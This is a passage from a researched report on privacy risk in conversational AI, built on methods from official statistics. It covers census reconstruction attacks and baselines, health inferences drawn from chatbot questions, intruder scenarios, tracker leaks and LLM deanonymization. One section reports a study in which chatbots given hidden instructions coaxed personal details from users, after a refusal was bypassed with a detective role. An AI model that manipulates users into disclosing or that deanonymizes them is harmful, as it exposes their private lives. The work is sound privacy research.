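Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, found that they could still predict people's race using census data protected by the new system. They tested their predictions on voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. Their method estimates the probability of each race from the voter's name, then adjusts it using census data about where the voter lives. With surnames alone, the prediction was wrong for 40.9 per cent of voters. Adding the protected census data cut this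 to 15.5 per cent. When the method used first, middle and last names, adding the census data cut the error from 19.0 to 10.2 per cent.

A group of differential privacy researchers replied to an earlier, 2021 version of this work, saying that such predictions were statistical inference and violated nobody's privacy. Kenny and colleagues agree that the predictions do not violate differential privacy. But they argue that differential privacy is only one definition, and that under the absolute standard an accurate prediction is as much a violation as finding someone's record. They think the public may care more about how easily others can learn a person's race than about where the information came from.

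Their figures compare predictions made with census data to predictions made without it. Kenny and colleagues say that any assessment has to take the baseline into account. The gain was uneven. When predictions used full names, census data changed the probability assigned to a voter's true race by an average factor of about 2 for white voters and 14 for Asian voters.

Jarmin and colleagues applied the with-and-without standard in their reply. The voter file dated from 2021 and the census answers from 2010. Some of the voters had lived in other states in 2010, so the North Carolina data did not contain their answers, yet the method could predict their race too. The information must have come from other people. Preventing such predictions would require making the race totals for each block too inaccurate to use for drawing voting districts.

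This is a good answer to the charge that the census leaked the voters' own answers. It doesn't settle whether people mind being predicted, and there is little evidence on that. *It's None of Their Damn Business* (Ruggles and Magnuson, 2023) examined 230 articles about census privacy in four American newspapers since 1881. Only five mentioned a risk that someone outside government would learn people's answers. Most of the others objected to the government's prying, which none of the three standards measures.

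### An attack without a baseline

The Bureau's own attack was open to a similar objection. In its early results, staff who knew people's correct address, age and sex inferred race and ethnicity with 75 per cent precision for 85 per cent of people. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, used a much simpler method, guessing that each person had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. Using only the address and data protected by the new system, he reached 75 per cent precision for 98 per cent of people. For 11 per cent, the guess was virtually certain because everyone in the block had the same race and ethnicity.

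The Bureau's own handbook says it is acceptable to guess that someone in Montana is white because 89 per cent of people there are. Francis argued that if that inference is harmless, the Bureau had not shown that its attack revealed anything more, and had no compelling evidence that it needed a new system. He did not conclude that the new system had failed.

Jarmin and colleagues objected that Francis's method is wrong about everyone who differs from the majority in their block. They also said his figure of 11 per cent was too high. The Bureau had filled in nearly 6 million missing people by copying details from others in their household or from neighbours. Both this and the swapping made blocks look more uniform than they were.

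They had a stronger objection to an earlier baseline by Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who simulated random guesses of people's age and sex and counted a guess as correct if it matched anyone in the block. Someone who guessed "50-year-old woman" every time would have scored about 57 per cent, although 50-year-old women made up less than 1 per cent of the population. A badly designed baseline can therefore make a real attack look no better than chance.

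### The Bureau adds baselines

A true with-and-without test would have meant removing each person from the census in turn, producing all the tables again, and repeating the attack. Abowd and colleagues considered this infeasible and used two simple guesses instead. The first is the most common race and ethnicity in the block. The second is a random guess in proportion to the block's make-up, so in a block that is 80 per cent white, the guess is "white" 80 per cent of the time.

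They also reported separate results for the roughly 3.4 million people they considered most exposed. Each of these people differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, was the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived in a block where only one set of records fitted the tables. The table shows the percentage of attempted guesses that were right.

| Group | Source of names and addresses | Bureau's attack | Most common value | Proportional guess |
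|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial files | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Census records | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed | Commercial files | **95.4%** | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed | Census records | **95.2%** | 2.5% | 20.2% |

Francis was right that, on average, an intruder with the commercial files would have done better to guess the majority than to use the reconstruction. But the majority guess is correct for most of the people in that average. For the most exposed people, the attack was right about 19 times in 20, and only because their own answers were in the tables.

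The 3.3 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a majority guess is bound to fail for people chosen for being in the minority. The proportional guess is a fairer comparison, and the attack still beat it by more than 70 percentage points. The rows are also hard to compare with each other, because the commercial files often listed people at the wrong address. These errors lower the figure in the first row but don't affect the third, which includes only people whose address was right.

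When the Bureau applied the 2020 system to the 2010 answers, the attack's guesses for the most exposed group were correct about 22 per cent of the time, close to the rate for the proportional guess. When half of all homes were swapped instead, the guesses were still correct about 76 per cent of the time. The 2020 system therefore removed most of the information the attack drew from people's own records, while leaving predictions about the majority intact.

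### A question about a drug

The three standards give different results for a conversation than for a census. Suppose 10 per cent of 60-year-olds in some region have type 2 diabetes, and people with the illness are 18 times as likely as others to ask a chatbot about the diabetes drug metformin. Out of 1,000 users aged 60, 100 have diabetes, and suppose 36 of them ask about the drug. Of the other 900, 18 ask, perhaps for a parent. An intruder who sees the question knows that the user is one of these 54 people, 36 of whom have diabetes, so the intruder's estimate of the chance that the user has diabetes rises from 10 to 67 per cent.

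Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by how much likelier the evidence is if the person has the illness:

odds after = odds before × 18 = (1 ÷ 9) × 18 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67 per cent. A second user tells the chatbot only her age and region, so the intruder can do no better than the regional rate of 10 per cent. The table assumes that the intruder already knew both users' age and region, for instance from their account details.

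| Standard | User who asks about metformin | User who gives only age and region |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 67% | 10% |
| Before-and-after | From 10% to 67% | No change |
| With-and-without | 67% with the question, 10% without it | No difference |

The last two rows agree, although the same two standards disagreed about smoking. The cancer study released a general finding together with the participants' own data, so separating them took some effort. In a conversation, they are already separate. During training, the model learned from other people's text that metformin goes with diabetes. The intruder therefore has that rule before reading the user's message, which adds only the mention of metformin.

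This limits how far the Census Bureau researchers' defence applies. They could say that a prediction of a voter's race came from other people's answers, combined with a name and address that were already public. A provider could likewise say that the link between metformin and diabetes came from other people, and removing this user's messages from the training data would hardly weaken it. But the link gives an intruder no reason to suspect that this user in particular has diabetes until the intruder reads the user's question. If the user deletes the question first, the intruder's estimate stays at 10 per cent.

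Deletion has to happen before a chatbot with memory notes that the user has diabetes, and it has to cover every message that supports that guess, such as another message about blood sugar.

The absolute standard does worst on common conditions. Suppose that 70 per cent of people over 75 in the region have high blood pressure. A limit of 60 per cent would flag every user the intruder knows to be over 75, even one who had only asked for a crossword clue. Like the rough population count, the crossword question would fail the standard because of what the intruder already knew.

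A comparison avoids this, but we still have to choose how to express the change. The next table assumes that, at every age, people with diabetes are 18 times as likely as people without it to ask the question about metformin.

| Diabetes rate for the user's age | Belief after the question | Rise in points | Belief multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 14 | 15 |
| 10% | 67% | 57 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 86% | 61 | 3.4 |

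The oldest user loses most if the increase in the intruder's confidence is measured in percentage points, but the youngest loses most if it is measured as a ratio. Jarmin and colleagues note that a tenfold increase in confidence may be acceptable if the intruder started at 1 in 10,000, but less acceptable if the intruder started higher. This is a reason to report both the starting and final confidence, since neither a difference nor a ratio shows both.

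### The user who says he smokes

The case is harder when an intruder applies the cancer study to a conversation. A man asks a chatbot whether nicotine patches cause dizziness and mentions that he has smoked since he was 16. Suppose that 2 per cent of men his age will develop lung cancer, but 10 per cent of smokers will. An intruder who reads the message raises the estimate of the man's risk from 2 to 10 per cent. Without the message, the estimate would be 2 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for metformin, so a strict with-and-without test counts the higher cancer risk as disclosed by his message.

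That seems right for diabetes but wrong for cancer, because the two users differ in what they can keep confidential. People often ask about metformin because they have diabetes, which they know and may not want to reveal. The smoker doesn't know whether he will get cancer. He revealed only that he smokes, and the link between smoking and cancer is a published finding that applies equally to every smoker.

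Jarmin and colleagues describe a calculation that can express this. The Bureau published exact state populations from the 2020 census, so no comparison could treat a person's state as hidden. They suggest keeping the state fixed and asking what changes if the person alters every other answer. Similarly, a researcher could keep the fact that the man smokes fixed and ask what the rest of his conversation adds. If it adds nothing about cancer, his estimated risk is 10 per cent with or without it. If he also mentions coughing up blood, the two estimates differ again, this time about an illness he may already have.

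The method is open to abuse, because a provider could also keep the question about metformin fixed, so that the inference no longer counts as a disclosure. When the guess is about something already true of the person, such as an illness or a religion, a more defensible rule is to keep fixed only what the intruder could have known without the conversation. A forecast from a fact that the person stated is better treated as a question of use, such as whether an insurer may act on it. The law may not settle the matter, since *An assessment of synthetic data generation, use and disclosure* (Pilgram, Fineberg and colleagues, 2025) found that Canada's federal privacy law is ambiguous about when data identify someone, especially when inferences are involved.

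### When the guess is wrong

Of the 54 people who asked about metformin, 18 do not have diabetes. An employer who assumes they do may treat them as badly as the other 36. Yet a study that reports only accuracy counts each of these 18 as a success for privacy, because the intruder guessed wrong.

Duncan and Lambert considered this problem for released records. Their measure of disclosure depends on what the intruder believes, so it can count a disclosure even when a confident intruder is mistaken. They argue that if a false match is hard to deny and does as much damage as a true one, the office should try to convince the intruder that matching is unwise. Making matches less accurate is not enough if intruders keep making them.

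Whether an intruder acts depends on the costs. In Duncan and Lambert's model, the intruder compares the expected loss from a wrong match with the expected loss from making no match. The same reasoning applies to the guess about diabetes. If *p* is the intruder's belief, it pays to act when:

(1 − *p*) × cost of acting on a wrong guess < *p* × cost of missing a right one

At 67 per cent, acting is worthwhile if a wrong guess costs less than twice as much as a missed case. At 10 per cent, it is worthwhile only if a wrong guess costs less than a ninth as much. An advertiser who loses a fraction of a penny on each wasted advert might target every 60-year-old in the region without reading any messages. A careful insurer might not act even at 67 per cent. The message changes the decision only for intruders whose relative costs fall between these two limits.

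Duncan and Lambert also describe an intruder who wants to discredit the office and will announce a match even if it is likely to be wrong. Making matches less accurate does not stop this person. The chatbot equivalent would be someone who publishes a model's guess about a politician's health. A denial might not help the politician much, since it may only be convincing if the politician releases medical records.

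### Baselines for a study of conversations

A study that measures what models infer from conversations needs at least one baseline guess that uses none of the person's text. The simplest baseline is the most common value among the people tested. A more demanding one is the same model's guess from everything the intruder would have anyway, such as the account's country and the user's age. If the model does equally well without the messages, the messages disclosed nothing new about that attribute.

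Researchers can also run the with-and-without comparison on single messages, whereas the Census Bureau lacked the resources to run it on single people. A researcher removes the question about metformin, leaves the rest of the history in place and asks the model again. The change in the model's answer shows how much that message contributed. The InferPriv experiment did something similar by repeating each task without the records that pointed to a secret. Researchers should also report the model's confidence and how many people it wrongly labelled with a sensitive attribute, since a confident mistake can do harm that an accuracy score does not measure.

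The census also shows why researchers should report results separately for people who differ from the majority. In Zaman and Garimella's sample, always guessing "male" is correct for every man and no woman. The model's average lead of 10 points over that guess combines a loss of 11 points for men with a gain of 50 points for women. Guessing in proportion to the sample would be correct for 34 per cent of the women, while the model was correct for 50 per cent. The model's lead over proportional guessing is about 23 points for men and 16 for women.

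## Who the intruder is: scenarios from official statistics and from conversational AI

How much an intruder learns from a message depends on what they already know. An ex-partner who reads someone's chatbot history already knows the age, job and town that a stranger would have to infer. Statistical offices deal with this by writing scenarios that each describe one kind of intruder, what that person wants and how they might try to get it.

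### How offices specify an intruder

Early research on disclosure mostly assumed that an attack was under way and calculated its chance of success. In 1991 Marsh and colleagues, who wanted the British census office to release samples of anonymous records, divided the risk into two factors:

P(identification) = P(attempt) × P(identification, if someone attempts it)

They calculated that an attempt would almost certainly fail, and reasoned that hardly anyone would therefore make one.

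Mark Elliot and Angela Dale questioned this argument in Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical disclosure control* (1999). Marsh and colleagues had considered a company that matches its own database against the census. Other intruders would use different methods and have different chances of success. A journalist who wants to discredit the census, for example, needs only one match and can pick whoever is easiest to find. Elliot and Dale therefore start from the intruder's motive and work through 11 components of an attack. The table applies the main components to their journalist and to an invented ex-partner.

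| Component | Journalist with a sample of census records | Ex-partner with a chatbot history |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Discredit the census | Win a custody dispute |
| Means | Statistical and computing skills, public registers | A chatbot, and years of living together |
| Opportunity | A copy from a licensed user, or a stolen one | A laptop that is still logged in |
| Key variables | Age, job and area | None needed, because the account is the target's |
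| Target variables | Nothing in particular | Drinking, mental illness |
| Success | A good story, even without a confirmed match | A fact that might sway the court |
| Other ways to get it | Find a different scandal | Ask mutual friends |

Key variables are facts that the intruder knows from elsewhere and can also find in the data, so the intruder can use them to link a person to a record. *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020), a guide from the UK Anonymisation Network (UKAN), treats them as the pivotal part of a scenario. Any quasi-identifier could serve as a key variable, but a particular intruder can use only the ones they know. The intruder may get them from another dataset, public sources such as social media, local knowledge such as what a house looks like, or knowing the person.

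Elliot and Dale prefer keys that stay the same over time and that people report accurately. Unusual values are more useful than common ones. In the British census, lacking an inside toilet set a household apart, while having one revealed almost nothing. Mentioning a "hook turn" gave away a Melbourne driver in the same way.

An intruder also does much better if they know that the target is in the data, which statisticians call response knowledge. Without it, a matching record may belong to someone similar who answered the survey instead of the target.

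Errors in the data make it harder for an intruder to match records to people. Elliot and Dale estimated in 1998 that mistakes and differences between files cut the number of correct unique matches by as much as two thirds. UKAN warns offices not to rely on this, because any one person's record may be free of errors. Chat histories have another source of error, because someone who asks about metformin may be asking on behalf of a parent.

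### The standard intruders

The simplest intruder comes across, by chance, a record that seems to describe someone they know. UKAN imagines a researcher browsing a dataset who finds a 16-year-old widower with a baby, living in the researcher's own area. The researcher has a neighbour who fits this description and assumes the record is his. The researcher could be wrong, because the 2011 census counted seven 16-year-old widowers in the UK. Such an encounter is unlikely in a large file but a serious possibility in a staff satisfaction survey, where the file is small and the managers who read it know the staff and who took part.

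This neighbour scenario applies to conversation almost unchanged. A manager who reads a workplace chatbot's logs is in the same position as one who reads the staff survey, but has far more detail by which to recognise people. The parents who could tell which referee was on dialysis are also neighbours in this sense.

Other intruders attack on purpose, and they differ in whom they want to find. Statisticians often call them the prosecutor, the journalist and the marketer. Suppose the office has deleted the names from the invented file, but each of these intruders has a list of the names, ages, jobs and towns of all five people in it.

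| Intruder | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Find one chosen person, such as Anna | Two rows fit, so a guess is right half the time |
| Journalist | Find anyone at all | Certain success with Omar, the only 58-year-old vet |
| Marketer | Match as many people as possible | Three of the five right on average |

The journalist can succeed even with a file that protects almost everyone, so an office that fears bad publicity has to protect its most unusual records.

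Elliot and Dale describe the same goals without these nicknames. They also describe reverse attacks, where the intruder starts with a distinctive record and looks for the person in the outside world. Someone who has an anonymous chat log and wants to know who wrote it would have to work this way.

Under guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an organisation that wants to release data as anonymous has to consider whether a "motivated intruder" would be likely to identify anyone. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and who will make enquiries or even advertise for people with information. The intruder could be a stalker, an estranged partner or an investigative journalist. For high-value data, such as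 financial records, the ICO also expects the organisation to consider intruders who have specialist knowledge or will commit crimes.

The most extreme case is the maximum-knowledge intruder, which Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer include among the ideas that might unify their field. This intruder has both the complete original file and the protected one, and tries only to work out which records correspond. The intruder would have nothing left to learn, but is a useful benchmark because if they can't match the records, no one else should be able to. *Assessing disclosure risks for synthetic data with arbitrary intruder knowledge* starts from a slightly weaker intruder, who knows all but one value in the confidential data, and examines how the risk changes as the intruder knows less. That version is hard to apply to a conversation, which has no fixed list of values, but the nearest equivalent is an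 intruder who has read every message except one.

### Testing with people who play the intruder

Offices can also ask people to attack a file and see how far they get. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer divide such a test into four stages:

1. **Gathering.** Testers collect information about particular people, usually by searching the internet.
2. **Preparation.** They put this information into the same form as the file, for example by deciding which occupation code fits a job title on social media.
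3. **Attack.** They link the information to records, partly with software and partly by hand, and weigh the evidence for and against each link.
4. **Verification.** Someone, often from another organisation, checks the final list of matches against the truth.

Gathering takes the most labour, while preparation and attack take the most expertise. In one test, gathering information on 100 people took about three person-months, or nearly five hours per person. The testers then tried again with extra data from a commercial broker.

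Because of this cost, Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer recommend intruder tests only for new kinds of data, where the usual risk measures are hard to calibrate. A test can also serve as evidence. Under freedom of information law, a UK statistical office may have to justify withholding a detailed table, and *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* notes that theoretical risk assessments often fail to satisfy a court.

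Conversation is a new kind of data in this sense, and testing it takes much less labour. To infer an attribute, the tester doesn't need to gather anything, because the person has already supplied the text. The text needs little preparation, since a model can read "I do nights on the ward" without an occupation code. A model also gets through a profile far faster than the human readers in Staab and colleagues' study. Naming an unknown writer still takes searching, although models can now do part of that, as the next section describes.

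Verifying a guess has not become any easier. Zaman and Garimella had to survey their donors to learn which guesses were right, and a real intruder can seldom do that.

### When skill is no longer scarce

Elliot and Dale's intruder needs statistical skill to choose a matching technique and computing skill to apply it. Few people have both skills, and this scarcity protected official data to some extent but protects conversations much less.

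Someone who obtains a set of chat logs is the closest match to the intruder in official statistics. A hacker or a rogue employee could steal the logs, but an intruder may not need to break any rules, since Mollaeefar and colleagues collected their logs from public links. With a language model, the intruder can search the logs for every user with a given illness or debt, as a marketer would, or for one user who is easy to trace, as a journalist would.

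A more ordinary intruder already has the text. A landlord has a tenant's emails, and a husband who is getting divorced has years of messages from his wife. Either of them can paste the messages into a chatbot and ask it to infer things about the writer's health or finances. The husband is a neighbour in the statisticians' sense, because he knows his wife, and a prosecutor, because he is targeting her specifically. The scenarios in official statistics don't cover him, because they involve released data, and his wife sent him the messages herself.

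Marsh and colleagues expected low odds of success to deter people from trying. That argument assumes that an attempt takes a lot of time or money. The husband's attempt takes a minute and costs almost nothing, so he may try even if he expects a poor answer. If a commercial chatbot refuses, he could use a model that runs on his own computer.

"Motivated intruder" is still a good description of such people. The ICO's definition requires only reasonable competence, and a reasonably competent person can do much more now than in 2012, when the test first appeared in the regulator's code. The ICO has taken some account of this, and its list of sources an intruder may use now includes "AI tools, such as generative AI chatbot tools", alongside libraries, church records and press archives.

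This wording treats chatbots as one of the places where an intruder might look things up. It does not tell testers to give a model the data itself and ask what it can infer, although such inference is the greater danger with conversations. The test is also about identity. The ICO does not count an educated guess about who someone is as disclosure, even if the guess is correct. A tester could therefore pass a set of logs because nobody can name the writers, without asking what a husband could learn from them if he already knows who wrote them. The ICO is reviewing the guidance after a change in the law in 2025.

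### The provider as intruder

In official statistics, the intruder is always someone outside the statistical office. Skinner, in *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data*, assumes that the threat comes from a hypothetical person with access to the published outputs. The office has respondents' names and answers, but statisticians treat it as a trusted custodian because it has legal duties of confidentiality and no interest in any one respondent.

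Official statistics can assume a trusted data custodian, but conversational AI cannot, because a provider has reasons to learn about individual users. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memories that a user asks a chatbot to save from memories that the provider's software infers from past chats. Inferred memories help the chatbot tailor its replies, which many users want. Advertising gives providers another reason to learn about users, and both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot have introduced ads.

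*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the selection of adverts in ChatGPT as internal and states that advertisers receive neither conversations nor memories. This is good protection by the usual test of disclosure control, since the text never leaves the custodian, but it protects users only from the advertisers. Advertisers can also send information to OpenAI by installing a script on their own websites that reports page views and purchases.

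In Elliot and Dale's terms, few intruders could be better placed than a provider. It has the whole conversation history, often with a name or email address attached, and a powerful model to read it with. It doesn't need to identify anyone, so the only remaining question is which attributes it infers. This doesn't show that a provider infers its users' illnesses or politics, or that the law would allow it to, but it does mean that a risk assessment that starts at release leaves out the party with the most knowledge.

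Studies that count outside companies also leave out the company that runs the chatbot. Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbots and found three that contacted no third party: Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. But Gemini put words from the user's message in the web page's title, and the title went to Google Analytics, which Google also owns. The LeakyLM report from IMDEA Networks excludes Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI because the companies that run them also track people across the web.

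### A chatbot that asks

An intruder in official statistics has to work with whatever the office releases, even if that includes answers to database queries. A chatbot in the intruder's role can question the person directly. An intruder who only reads a question about metformin can't be sure that the writer has diabetes, but a chatbot can find out by asking whether the drug is for them.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how well this works in a randomised trial with 502 people. They built 12 chatbots by combining three models with four sets of hidden instructions. An ordinary version just chatted, and a direct version asked for personal details at every turn. A "user-benefit" version answered the person's question before asking for details. A "reciprocal" version also offered sympathy, told short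 stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and learned its full purpose afterwards.

All three prying versions drew out significantly more personal details than the ordinary one. The direct and user-benefit versions obtained the most, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal version obtained less. More than 90 per cent of people who talked to a prying chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24 per cent when a form asked for details in return for a more personal chat. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income.

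The comparison with the form probably makes the chatbots look more effective at eliciting personal information than they are. People can freely skip an optional form, while people paid to chat may feel obliged to answer. The researchers also checked some answers against the recruitment site's records and confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit version, four to the reciprocal version and three to the ordinary one.

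The reciprocal version drew out fewer details, but more of them may have been true. People also considered it less of a privacy risk than the other two prying versions and trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot. It is the most worrying of the three because a user who notices nothing odd has no reason to stop or lie.

The trial also shows that this intruder needs little skill. The models refused a plain request to collect personal details, but the researchers got around this by giving them a role such as detective. They changed only the instructions and did no further training. Anyone can publish a chatbot made this way on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store, which hosts more than 3 million.

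The assumption that the intruder is passive therefore fails for conversation. It can fail even when nobody means harm, as it did for Kaneko and colleagues' chatbot with memory.

### Text that reaches trackers

Many websites contain trackers, which are scripts that report visitors' activity to advertising and analytics companies. A tracker usually records each page's address and title, such as "Men's running shoes" on a shop's website. A chatbot website often generates a title for each conversation from the user's first message and uses it as the page title, so an ordinary tracker records a summary of what the user asked.

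In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues audited the websites of 42 chat platforms in *Penny for Your Prompts*, 25 of them general and 17 specialised in health, law or education. They created accounts, sent the same test messages to each platform of a given type and searched the outgoing traffic for the text. Conversation titles reached trackers on 21 platforms, and users' messages reached them word for word on nine. Both totals count iAsk twice, because the researchers tested its companion mode separately. One of the test messages that leaked from a health chatbot began "I've been feeling really anxious".

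On 19 of the 21 platforms, the user's email address also went to an outside company, and on 15 of these a single company received both the address and the conversation's title or text. On eight of the 15, the address and the conversation data arrived in the same request or with a shared identifier, such as a cookie. On the other seven, the company would have to link them less reliably, for instance through the user's IP address. Many platforms send the email as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the address. A company can still recognize its own customers by running the same calculation on their addresses and looking for a match.

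These companies resemble the marketer, who wants to match as many people as possible. But the marketer in official statistics has to match records by age, job and town, and gets some matches wrong. An email address makes most of that matching unnecessary.

A later IMDEA Networks study by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, found similar leaks. All nine of the well-known services it examined contained at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on conversation links, titles, messages or screenshots. A link can reveal as much as the text, because some services let anyone with the link open the conversation. According to LeakyLM, this was always true for people who used xAI's Grok without an account.

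Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbots with the message "pregnancy test near me" and found that three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent both the message and parts of the reply to a Microsoft service that records how people use a page. Bekos and colleagues tested the same three and reported no leaked messages. The websites may have changed between the audits. The methods also differed, since Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the traffic before searching it, while Bekos and colleagues describe a search for plain and web-encoded text. Both lists of leaking services are probably incomplete.

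The audits show what these companies receive but not how they use it. Bekos and colleagues describe the capture as inadvertent, and LeakyLM reports no evidence that any tracker has read a conversation. In Elliot and Dale's terms, the companies have the means, the opportunity and, because of their business, a general motive, but nobody has observed an attempt.

The leaks are also fairly easy to fix. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question before Bekos and colleagues finished their study, and TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, changed its settings after they reported the problem. Jazlan and colleagues found much less tracking in private chat modes. But a company can also forward data from its own servers, where ad blockers and audits of browser traffic can't detect it. LeakyLM found that Grok's website was set up to send a conversation's link and title to Meta and TikTok this way after the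 user's third message, if the user had accepted optional cookies.

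## Linking a conversation to a named person

A company that receives a user's email address along with a conversation already knows whose conversation it is. An intruder who has only the text must find the writer in another source that includes names. Statisticians call this record linkage. Researchers also use it, for example to check a register of deaths to see which hospital patients have died.

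### How record linkage works

Suppose an intruder has the invented file without its names, and a public list of names, ages, jobs and towns. The intruder compares each row of the file with each row of the list and scores how well the pair agrees. Doidge, Christen and Harron, in *Quality assessment in data linkage*, describe the usual way of scoring, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised. It needs two probabilities for each variable:

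- *m* is the chance that two records agree if they belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people change jobs and forms contain mistakes.
- *u* is the chance that two records agree if they belong to different people, in other words by coincidence.

These give a weight for each variable:

weight if the records agree = log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)

weight if they disagree = log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

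The intruder adds the weights to get a total for the pair, as the Statistical Society of Canada explains in its outline of the method. The probabilities below are invented.

| Variable | *m* | *u* | Weight if they agree | Weight if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −4.3 |
| Job | 0.80 | 0.01 | +6.3 | −2.3 |
| Town | 0.90 | 0.05 | +4.2 | −3.2 |

A pair that agrees on everything scores about 16. If the public list is newer than the file and describes Omar as retired, his pair scores only about 7. An intruder who accepts every pair that scores above 10 would miss him. The same intruder would wrongly link Omar's row to any other 58-year-old vet in Milford, because that pair also scores about 16.

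Lowering the threshold finds more of the true matches, which raises recall, but it also lets in more false ones, which usually lowers precision.

### Why precision falls in a larger pool

In the example, two strangers agree on all three variables with a probability of 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000, if the variables are independent. Two records of the same person agree on all three with a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 68.4 per cent. The table shows the results when an intruder searches the pool for 1,000 people who are all in it and accepts every full agreement.

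| Records in the pool | Correct links | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 684 | 10 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 684 | 100 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 684 | 1,000 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 684 | 10,000 | 6% |

A larger pool contains more strangers who match the same evidence by coincidence, so a method that works in a small test can fail in a large population. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) built a model to forecast how accuracy falls as the pool grows. If a technique correctly identifies 99 per cent of people in a pool of 100 and 80 per cent in a pool of 1,000, they forecast about 21 per cent in a pool of 10,000.

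The intruder can compensate with more detail. One more variable on which only 1 per cent of strangers match the target would cut the false links by a factor of 100. A public list may have no further variables, but a long conversation can contain dozens of such details.

### Doing the same with free text

The scoring method needs data in columns, which a conversation doesn't have. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the task of linking free text to a person into four steps. A model first extracts facts that might help identify the writer, including facts the text only implies. Software then searches a pool of candidates for the most similar descriptions. Next, a model compares these shortlisted candidates with the writer, checking for rare shared details and contradictions. Finally, the model assigns the match a confidence level,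 and the intruder ignores any match below a chosen threshold.

Comparing candidates replaces the agreement weights, and the model's confidence level replaces the threshold. The intruder does not have to estimate *m* and *u*, because the model assesses whether a shared detail is rare. But a given confidence level does not correspond to a fixed probability of a correct match, so the intruder has to check it on cases with known answers. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's matches were right 97 per cent of the time when it reported "very high" confidence, but only 44 per cent when it reported "high".

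The pool can also be the whole web. In that case the intruder uses an agent, a model that runs its own searches and decides what to look for next.

### Tests on matched pairs

To measure success, researchers need pairs of profiles known to belong to the same person. Lermen and colleagues obtained them in three ways. First, they found 987 LinkedIn profiles that their owners had linked to from Hacker News, a technology forum. They then used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. Second, they separated Reddit users' posts in the main film forum from the same users' posts in specialist film forums. Third, they split other Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later half, with a one-year gap between them.

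The table gives recall at 99 per cent precision, where one in 100 accepted matches is wrong. The older method adapts a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names.

| Known profile and hidden profile | Candidates | With language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile and Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Main film forum and specialist film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
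| Earlier and later Reddit comments | 10,000 | About 33% | Near 0% |

At 90 per cent precision, the language models found up to 68 per cent of matches, while the older method still found almost none. On the Hacker News task, they found 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45 per cent for a million candidates by extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale. That projection is weak evidence, since Rocher and colleagues found that this kind of extrapolation produced large errors for other identification techniques.

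In the film test, the model matched a larger share of users when they had revealed more. It was given only film titles, ratings and dates. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

None of these pairs closely matches what someone hiding their identity would write. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile aren't hiding who they are, so they write openly about their employers and cities. The two halves of a split profile come from one person using one account on one site, whereas someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness may avoid subjects that would identify them. The one-year gap makes the split more realistic by removing shared references to current events, but it doesn't reproduce that caution.

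Lermen and colleagues accept that they may overstate recall for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets, so any match the method reports is likely to be right. That conclusion doesn't follow, because precision also falls when the method finds fewer targets. Suppose the method looks for 1,000 people, finds 680 and names 76 others wrongly, which is 90 per cent precision. If real targets are harder and it finds only 100, the same 76 errors reduce precision to 57 per cent. The intruder could raise the threshold, but would then find even fewer targets.

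In most of the tests, everyone also has a match in the pool. For the split Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find 9 per cent of matches at 90 per cent precision. Among a million targets, 100 would then have a match, and the method would find nine of them. To keep its precision at 90 per cent, it could make only one wrong match across the million targets. The researchers tested 5,000 people without a match, far too few to establish such a low error rate.

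### Interviews conducted by an AI

The closest evidence on conversation comes from interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic redacted some details before releasing the transcripts.

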